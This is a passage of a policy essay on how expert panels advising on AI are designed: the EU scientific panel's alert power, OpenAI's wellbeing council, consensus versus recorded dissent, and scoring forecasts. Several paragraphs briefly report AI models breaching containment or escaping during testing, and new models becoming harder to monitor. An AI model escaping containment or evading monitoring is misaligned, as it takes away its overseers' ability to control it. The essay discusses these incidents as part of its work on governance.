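Getting evidence may be the panel's biggest difficulty. A third of the members must support a request for a company's documents, and the AI Office can still refuse it. If the request succeeds, only the member leading the task and two contributors may see the documents. An alert would then need votes from at least 28 other members, who would have to rely on what those three told them. The Commission also pays members only for tasks that the AI Office has requested, so those who prepare an alert on their own initiative work unpaid.

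The alert power took effect on 2 August 2026, and no alert had become public by early December. The Commission started enforcement without one in August, when it sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies after several hacking incidents. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, called these requests the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act.

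The panel then held its special meeting on 9 October, where members discussed loss of control, AI that improves itself, and whether people can still monitor what models do, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The same day, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the EU's rules adequate for dealing with rogue agents, as The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reported. Meeting independent scientists that day probably made her assurance more convincing. Others were less sure, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing.

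The panel then contributed to the questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission lists questions about every case in which a model breached containment, any effects in the EU, and what the companies had changed since. A competent official could have thought of these without the panel. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) mentions a more specialised question, about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. That subject had been on the panel's agenda in October, so the question is the best sign so far that the scientists affected what the AI Office asked. It isn't conclusive, because the AI Office helps to run the panel's secretariat and may have raised the subject itself.

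The power to issue alerts may be useful even though it hasn't been used. An alert adds little when an incident is already in the news and the Commission is investigating. It would matter more if members learned of a danger that the AI Office preferred to ignore. The possibility of an embarrassing vote may also persuade officials to deal with a concern early. But outsiders can't tell whether there have been no alerts because this deterrent works or because members wouldn't dare to issue one.

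### Councils that companies appoint

Companies have set up expert groups with much weaker powers. In March 2019 Google announced an eight-member external council to advise it on AI ethics. One member was Luciano Floridi, who had just helped write the EU guidelines. Google planned four meetings that year and gave the council no veto over its products. Thousands of employees signed a petition against another member, Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. One of the other members withdrew, and Google dissolved the council on 4 April, little more than a week after announcing it.

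Google's council never met, so it can't have informed any decision. James's appointment was widely seen as an attempt to reassure conservatives, and Google lost support among its own staff over it. A company that chooses members for the groups they represent can lose the acceptance it wanted, even before those members give any advice.

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI has lasted longer. According to OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), its members advise the company, pose questions and help define healthy interactions with AI. The company had already consulted many of them informally while developing parental controls. Their role doesn't include inspecting company records or blocking a product, and OpenAI wrote in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it "remains accountable for the choices we make".

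A dispute began within hours of the council's launch on 14 October 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults. All eight members reportedly warned against the plan. They feared that users would become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that children would get access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. The fear about children had good grounds, since the company's age check at one point misclassified about 12% of underage users as adults.

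OpenAI had decided to offer an erotic mode before its council of wellbeing advisors warned against it. The company carried on after the warning, then postponed the feature indefinitely in early March 2026. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* reports that OpenAI wanted to concentrate on other products and also cited internal concerns and technical problems. The council's warning may have contributed to those concerns, but the age check's failures were reason enough for a delay, and OpenAI maintained that the feature was still coming. The warning became widely known through the Wall Street Journal's reporting, which put pressure on OpenAI that the council had no formal power to apply.

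## Which design choices trade accuracy against acceptance?

OpenAI picked the members of its wellbeing council and could ignore their warning, whereas the EU's AI Office has to make a decision if its scientific panel sends an alert. Rules like these affect how much an expert body finds out and how many people listen. Some make its findings more accurate but harder for governments or the public to accept, while a few can improve both accuracy and acceptance.

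| Choice | Likely to favour accuracy | Likely to favour acceptance | Real trade-off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select members by expertise or by country | Expertise | Country | Partly |
| Leave the text to authors or have governments approve it | Authors' control | Approval | Yes |
| Cover a narrow or a wide subject | Narrow | Wide | Yes, for a single body |
| Report yearly or every few years | Depends on how fast the subject changes | Every few years | Yes |
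| Use company data or only published sources | Company data | Published sources | Yes, but an intermediary can ease it |
| Record dissent or seek consensus | Dissent | Consensus, probably by a little | Weak |
| Disclose members' interests or keep them private | Disclosure | Disclosure | No |

The evidence for these judgements is uneven. Nobody seems to have compared two AI panels that differ in only one rule, so most of the evidence comes from older expert bodies that work on other subjects.

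### Members and governments

Governments are more likely to heed a panel that includes people from their part of the world. When the General Assembly appointed the UN's AI panel, Iran urged that the "voice of developing countries must be heard", according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*. Limiting each country's seats reduces accuracy more when the right experts are scarce. The UN had so many applicants that it could probably meet its quotas without appointing anyone weak. But participants at a workshop described by Jackson and colleagues said that few people know both AI and a field such as biological weapons. A quota could exclude one of those people.

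A varied membership can also improve accuracy. For any group,

Squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − variance of their estimates

Suppose the true value is 10 and two similar experts both estimate 18, so their average is wrong by 8. If someone who estimates 0 replaces one of them, the average becomes 9, which is wrong by only 1, even though the new member is further from the truth. A change like this helps only if members make different mistakes. Forty people from forty countries may all have trained in the same few departments, so a quota by country is a rough substitute for variety in training and outlook.

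Government approval is a clearer trade-off, since IPCC delegates can remove accurate findings that inconvenience them but then find the remaining text harder to disown. The evidence that accuracy suffers is good, because researchers have compared drafts with final texts, but the evidence that acceptance improves is weaker.

*The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) describes two intermediate arrangements. Governments also approve the summaries of IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity, but usually in less detail than the IPCC's. At UNSCEAR, the UN's committee on atomic radiation, governments supply data and review drafts but do not approve them, and the General Assembly then acknowledges the reports in a resolution. UNSCEAR has kept its authority for about seventy years, but it studies a fairly stable science and stays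 away from economics and safety standards, both of which would be hard for an AI panel.

*AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) suggests replacing consensus with voting. A council of 40 governments would review the experts' yearly report. Any government could add a footnote of dissent, but changing the text would take two-thirds of the council, or 27 votes. This would prevent a few governments from deleting a finding on their own, which they can do at the IPCC.

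Under the proposal, the council must also approve the whole report by two-thirds, so 14 governments, too few to change a sentence directly, could threaten to block publication unless it is changed. Preventing this would require a rule that the experts' text comes out on a fixed date whether or not the council approves it. The proposal also lets 27 governments insert a statement that the experts think is false. IPCC authors can refuse such a statement, and giving the experts the same veto would fix this problem.

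### Scope

A small team can study a narrow subject in depth, and there is less to disagree about. Pouget and colleagues point out that choosing one also signals to many countries that their concerns come second. Low-income countries may worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about its most advanced forms, and when the UN panel was appointed, China said that helping countries build AI capacity should be a "core issue". A broad subject brings such countries in, but it slows the work and may obscure the warnings about advanced AI that Britain or the United States wanted.

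Narrow reports also have an accuracy problem. Jackson and colleagues note that if analysts model only some of the ways AI could cause harm, their total is a lower bound on the risk. An official who mistakes it for the full risk will be too relaxed.

Covering more subjects also gives governments more reasons to reject a report. In the International Assessment of Agricultural Knowledge, Science and Technology for Development, more than 400 experts favoured ecological farming and criticised industrial agriculture. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) reports that the United States, Canada and Australia were among the countries that rejected the final assessment. A broad AI report that judged business models as well as technical risks could also be rejected. Dividing the work into separate groups, as the IPCC does,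 helps because a dispute over economics need not delay the chapters on safety tests.

### Speed

How often a panel should report depends on how quickly its evidence goes out of date. If the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, as the UN panel estimates, a six-month-old figure is too low by a factor of about 1.8 to 2.8, a year-old figure by a factor of 3.3 to 8, and a three-year-old figure by a factor of at least 35. Careful review could not make up for errors that large. But economists need years of data to measure AI's effects on wages, so a yearly deadline for that work mostly adds haste.

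Fast publication leaves less time for review and for consulting governments, so it can reduce both accuracy and acceptance. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI publishes short briefs between its comprehensive reports, the first of which is due in 2027 (UN Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). It released its brief on the Hugging Face breach on 21 September, within months of the incident, as an "advance unedited version". Tony Oweke notes in an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. Less scrutiny seems acceptable after a serious incident, provided the panel later corrects the brief and says what it changed.

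Jackson and colleagues report general agreement at the workshop that changes in the evidence should trigger updates, in addition to scheduled ones. Possible triggers include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack, or the failure of an assumption behind an earlier estimate. For this to work, a panel would have to list its main assumptions when it publishes. The UN panel could have responded even faster to the summer's events if it had stated in its July report which observations would change its view on loss of control.

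### Company data

A panel that uses only published sources will miss evidence that companies keep private, but anyone can check its work. If a panel relies on confidential data, outsiders have to trust both the company that supplied the data and the few experts who saw it.

Confidential data doesn't always make a panel more accurate, because a company that chooses which test results to share can mislead even a careful panel without falsifying anything. The panel learns most when it or the law decides what companies hand over.

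Pouget and colleagues suggest trusted intermediaries that would collect data from companies, remove identifying details and pass the results to scientists. NASA runs a similar reporting system for aviation safety incidents, which Jackson and colleagues say began because companies were reluctant to share such data directly with regulators. They add that developers would need legal protection for reports made in good faith, and that no organisation should both sell services to a developer and audit it. They also favour tiered disclosure, in which the main conclusions are public and only trusted bodies see details that might help an attacker.

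An intermediary eases the trade-off but doesn't remove it, because readers still can't examine the raw data. A panel could, however, tell them which companies supplied data, what kinds, and which companies refused. This would give readers some idea of what the panel might have missed, and give companies a reason to supply data.

### Consensus or recorded dissent

Suppose the five members of a panel put the chance of a severe AI accident next year at 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 40%. The accident would cause harm of 100, and a safety rule that would prevent it would cost 10, so the rule is worth adopting if the chance is above 10%.

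The panel wants a consensus statement. All five members can accept that the chance is "at least 1%", but the first would reject any higher minimum. Requiring consensus gives every expert a veto, as *Dynamically Consistent Objective and Subjective Rationality* (2020) observes of boards that act only when all members agree. The panel could also combine the five numbers.

| Reporting rule | Published figure | What an official who relies on it would do |
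|---|---|---|
| Highest minimum that all accept | At least 1% | Probably reject the rule |
| Median | 5% | Reject it |
| Average of the odds (geometric mean) | 6.6% | Reject it |
| Mean | 13.6% | Adopt it |
| Lowest maximum that all accept | At most 40% | Possibly adopt it, to be safe |

Every figure in the table correctly summarizes the same five opinions, but whether the government acts depends on which figure the panel reports. A chair who knew the threshold could get either result without changing anyone's mind, so a panel should choose its reporting rule before its members give their estimates.

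"At least 1%" is the most misleading of the five because every member agrees that it is true, yet it leads a busy official to think of 1%. The IPCC's 2007 sea-level range, which left out faster ice flow, had a similar problem. Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, supports seeking consensus but accepts that it can play down extreme outcomes, and notes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks.

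Publishing all five estimates shows that two members think the rule is clearly worthwhile and three think it isn't. This doesn't settle what the government should do, but it gives the government a reason to ask why the members disagree. The two most worried members may be the only ones who have tested such systems, or they may have assumed that companies will ignore obvious precautions.

The spread also shows how much it would be worth to find out. Suppose the government gives the five estimates equal weight. On the mean of 13.6% it should adopt the rule, at a cost of 10. Now suppose a quick study could establish which member is right. If it were one of the three lower estimates, the government would skip the rule and expect losses of 1, 2 or 5. If it were one of the higher two, it would adopt the rule and pay 10. The average loss would be

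(1 + 2 + 5 + 10 + 10) / 5 = 5.6

The study would therefore be worth up to 10 − 5.6 = 4.4, almost half the cost of the rule. If all five members had said 13.6%, the mean would be the same but there would be no disagreement for a study to resolve. Readers can't see this difference if the panel publishes only the mean.

Experience in drug development suggests that decision-makers can cope with disagreement. *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* (2017) describes a method in which experts first give their own estimates of, for example, how well a drug will work. They then discuss what a rational outsider who had heard them all would conclude, though none of them has to adopt that conclusion. When the experts could not agree even on that, they gave two or more estimates with reasons, and the paper reports that decision-makers found this very helpful.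 However, these decisions were made inside an organisation, where no opposition party could quote whichever estimate suited it.

Agreement may also make experts look more certain than they are. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) found that the ranges three experts agreed on after discussion tended to be narrower than those produced by mathematical averaging. The experts may have learned from each other, or the more doubtful ones may have given way, but the sample is too small to show which.

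Consensus helps win acceptance, but the experiments with consensus messages suggest that the effect is small. If AI experts agree, they should say so. When they disagree, wording that hides the disagreement probably gains little public support and can badly mislead officials.

### Interests and money

Disclosing members' interests can serve both accuracy and acceptance. It lets colleagues check a passage more closely when its writer has a stake in it, and gives readers less reason to suspect hidden interests. The IPCC's conflict-of-interest policy (2024) aims to avoid situations that could lead a reasonable person to "discount or dismiss" its work. The InterAcademy Partnership's *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* likewise states that allegations of bias can undermine an expert panel's report, however competent the panel's members are.

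The UN panel has already had this problem. In September 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The story appeared four days after the panel's brief on an incident at OpenAI. Such ties don't show that the brief is wrong, and the brief was hardly flattering to OpenAI. But the panel would have been in a better position if it had disclosed the ties itself in July.

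How a body discloses its members' interests also matters. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency puts members' disclosure forms in a searchable database, the World Health Organization publishes interests before meetings, and the IPCC keeps the forms confidential and has a committee review them. The IPCC's method can catch a biased author just as well, but outsiders have to trust the committee. Full publication may put off a few experts who value their privacy, though its effect on accuracy is a plausible inference rather than a measured result.

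Choosing where the money comes from is harder, because stable funding tends to be small. Velasco and colleagues compare three arrangements. The regular UN budget gives UNSCEAR secure funding but limits its size. The IPCC adds voluntary contributions, which allow larger operations but make it dependent on donors. IPBES has a trust fund and must keep raising money, which may affect what it studies. For the UN's AI panel, a pooled fund with no conditions would make it harder to link a donor to a finding, although donors might give less if they got no credit.

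### Two reports instead of one

Pouget and colleagues concluded from these conflicts that no single body could do everything. Their proposal came out of a workshop that the Carnegie Endowment and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held in July 2024. It called for two reports:

- **A UN report led by governments**, on a wide range of AI issues, with a cycle of several years and official approval much like the IPCC's. The negotiation itself would build relationships and willingness to act.
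- **A yearly report led by independent scientists**, on the risks of advanced AI only. Governments might endorse the list of questions but would not edit the answers, so the writers could discuss uncertain scenarios that delegates would fight over.

Each report could thus specialise. The UN could use the scientists' technical work, and the scientists would gain attention from a formal link with the UN. Pouget and colleagues warned against too close a link, because waiting for UN approval would slow the scientists down, and pressure to match the UN's findings could compromise their work.

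They found no ideal host for the scientists' report. The OECD has long produced yearly expert reports, but its 38 members are mostly rich countries, and China would be unlikely to join as an equal. The International Science Council, which brings together scientific bodies from around the world, is more inclusive but often depends on project funding. The national AI safety institutes had the closest contact with the technology but represented the fewest countries. In practice, Britain has kept running the report it started.

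The UN panel is also led by scientists, reports yearly and needs no government approval, so there are now two independent reports and none that governments negotiate. Pouget and colleagues had advised against this, warning that it could dilute the content on AI risks and lose the acceptance that government involvement brings. The dilution is not obvious so far, since the panel's first brief was entirely about loss of control. The loss of acceptance is easier to see, because the United States rejects the panel. But it objected to the UN having any role, and a report that needed American approval might never have appeared.

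The main objection to having two reports is that governments and companies can play them off against each other. Bommasani makes the related point that parallel efforts to form a consensus may fragment it. If each report correctly judges whether a danger is real 80% of the time, independently of the other, the two will disagree 32% of the time.

If both reports warn of the danger, the chance that it is real rises to 94%, compared with 80% after one warning. But the two will contradict each other 32% of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), even if both groups are honest and competent. A government that wants to learn would then correctly treat the question as open, while one that had already decided would cite whichever report suited it. The public may be confused, as many Americans were when the CDC and the pediatricians' academy gave different advice on vaccines.

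Reports that share authors, as the two current ones do, would contradict each other less, but their agreement would also be less informative. If the second report repeated the first, its warning would leave the chance at 80%.

A better remedy would be for the two groups to publish a short joint note after each report, listing where they disagree and whether the cause is different evidence, definitions or judgement. Neither would have to change its findings. A minister could still quote one report selectively, but critics could cite the note in reply. Jackson and colleagues argue similarly for using several risk models, since a disagreement between them shows which assumptions matter most. On balance, the objection is a reason to manage two reports carefully rather than have only one, because opponents of a single report can always find other scientists to quote.

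### A conference, a set of principles and five reforms

Bommasani, who helped write the safety report, argues that it is good at collecting evidence but that no one has a proper process for getting AI researchers to agree. He proposes three trials at NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, whose 2024 meeting drew more than 16,000 people. The trials are a standing working group, a special track for papers that try to resolve disputes, and debates with surveys before and after.

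He picks suitable subjects to start with, such as which safety tests are reliable and whether the computing power used to train a model is a good way to decide which models a law should cover. Researchers can make progress on these without agreeing about extinction. The surveys would also show whether debate changes minds. Debate barely changed minds in the 2022 forecasting tournament, but its participants were arguing about risks as far off as 2100.

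A NeurIPS consensus would have more authority with AI researchers than with governments. Bommasani calls a process legitimate if its participants are experts and other scientists can easily join, which leaves out government officials such as a finance minister in Nairobi. NeurIPS also depends heavily on AI industry money and draws many industry employees. Bommasani thinks it can handle these conflicts of interest with rules like those it uses for reviewing papers, but those rules deal with individual authors and would do little about an interest that thousands of participants share. The proposal is still worth trying because the trials require few resources and NeurIPS could drop them if they failed.

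The United Nations University brief by Velasco and colleagues gives more general advice. It recommends that expert bodies stay independent and avoid prescribing policy. They should also draw on social science, local knowledge and companies without creating conflicts of interest, and find new ways to handle the growing volume of research. These aims are sensible, but the brief doesn't explain what to do when they conflict. Its most useful claim is that experts are more credible when assessment is kept separate from regulation. UNSCEAR's history fits this claim, but the brief doesn't compare it with bodies that combine the two. Velasco also works for the UN office that coordinates the AI panel's secretariat.

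Tucker and colleagues, the Umeå University researchers, accept the UN panel as it is and propose five reforms:

1. Publish how the panel weighs evidence, chooses priorities and decides when members disagree, including what counts as consensus.
2. Publish meeting summaries, records of deliberation and replies to outside experts.
3. Present competing views with the evidence for each, and state the panel's confidence.
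4. Publish all interests and donations, with a standing committee that can exclude members from subjects where they have a conflict.
5. Pool the funding, and separate the panel's scientific work from its secretariat, which sits in a UN office with policy aims of its own.

Most of these would help the panel both inform decisions and legitimize them. The panel could carry out the first and third almost immediately, and the five-member example shows how much those two matter. Oweke reports that governments had not wanted to give the secretariat to that office, so the fifth should have some support.

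The second reform is more doubtful because it could make panel members less frank. The Health Council of the Netherlands meets in private to protect frankness. If every remark became public, a scientist from an authoritarian country might avoid criticising its government, and one who works in industry might avoid criticising an employer. The panel could instead publish its replies to reviewers and how members finally divided on each major finding, without names. This would give readers what they need to judge the findings and still let members change their minds in private.

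### Scoring a panel in public

Readers could judge a panel's work better if they knew how accurate it had been. Each year the panel could answer, say, twenty questions with definite dates and outcomes, such as whether reported losses from AI-enabled fraud will pass a certain amount. A year later an outside organisation would publish the Brier scores. It should compare them with a simple rule, such as extending the current trend, because a raw score depends heavily on how hard the questions are:

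Skill = 1 − panel's score / simple rule's score

If the panel scores 0.12 and the simple rule 0.16, the panel's skill is 0.25. A skill of zero would mean that the government could have done as well by using the simple rule.

The panel shouldn't write all the questions itself, because members who wanted a good record could fill the list with things that are almost certain. Outsiders could choose half of the questions, and the same ones should return each year where possible. Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* calls for measures that stay comparable from year to year, because otherwise nobody can tell whether policy is reducing risk. Comparable measures would also make scoring easier.

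At twenty questions a year, one year's results would reveal little about a panel's accuracy. If the panel gives each of twenty independent events a 20% chance, anything from one to seven of them happening would be unremarkable. With a hundred such forecasts, the normal range is roughly 12 to 28, which is narrow enough to reveal serious overconfidence. Collecting that many would take five years, or less if the panel answered more questions each year.

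Scoring a panel's predictions would probably make them more accurate, since members would find out when they were wrong and would have to turn phrases like "lacks the capabilities" into probabilities. Acceptance could rise or fall, because a good record would give people a reason for trust that doesn't depend on famous names, but a bad one would give opponents a number to quote. That risk may be why no AI panel has volunteered to be scored. But a panel that is often wrong ought to lose some influence, and a government that wants advice for its content should want to know how accurate its panel is.

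The scores wouldn't measure how well a panel explains conflicting studies, and they couldn't test its estimates of catastrophe. For those estimates, Jackson and colleagues suggest checking parts of a risk model, for example by comparing an estimate of how much AI helps novice hackers with an experiment in which some novices get access to AI. A panel could publish those checks beside its yearly scores.
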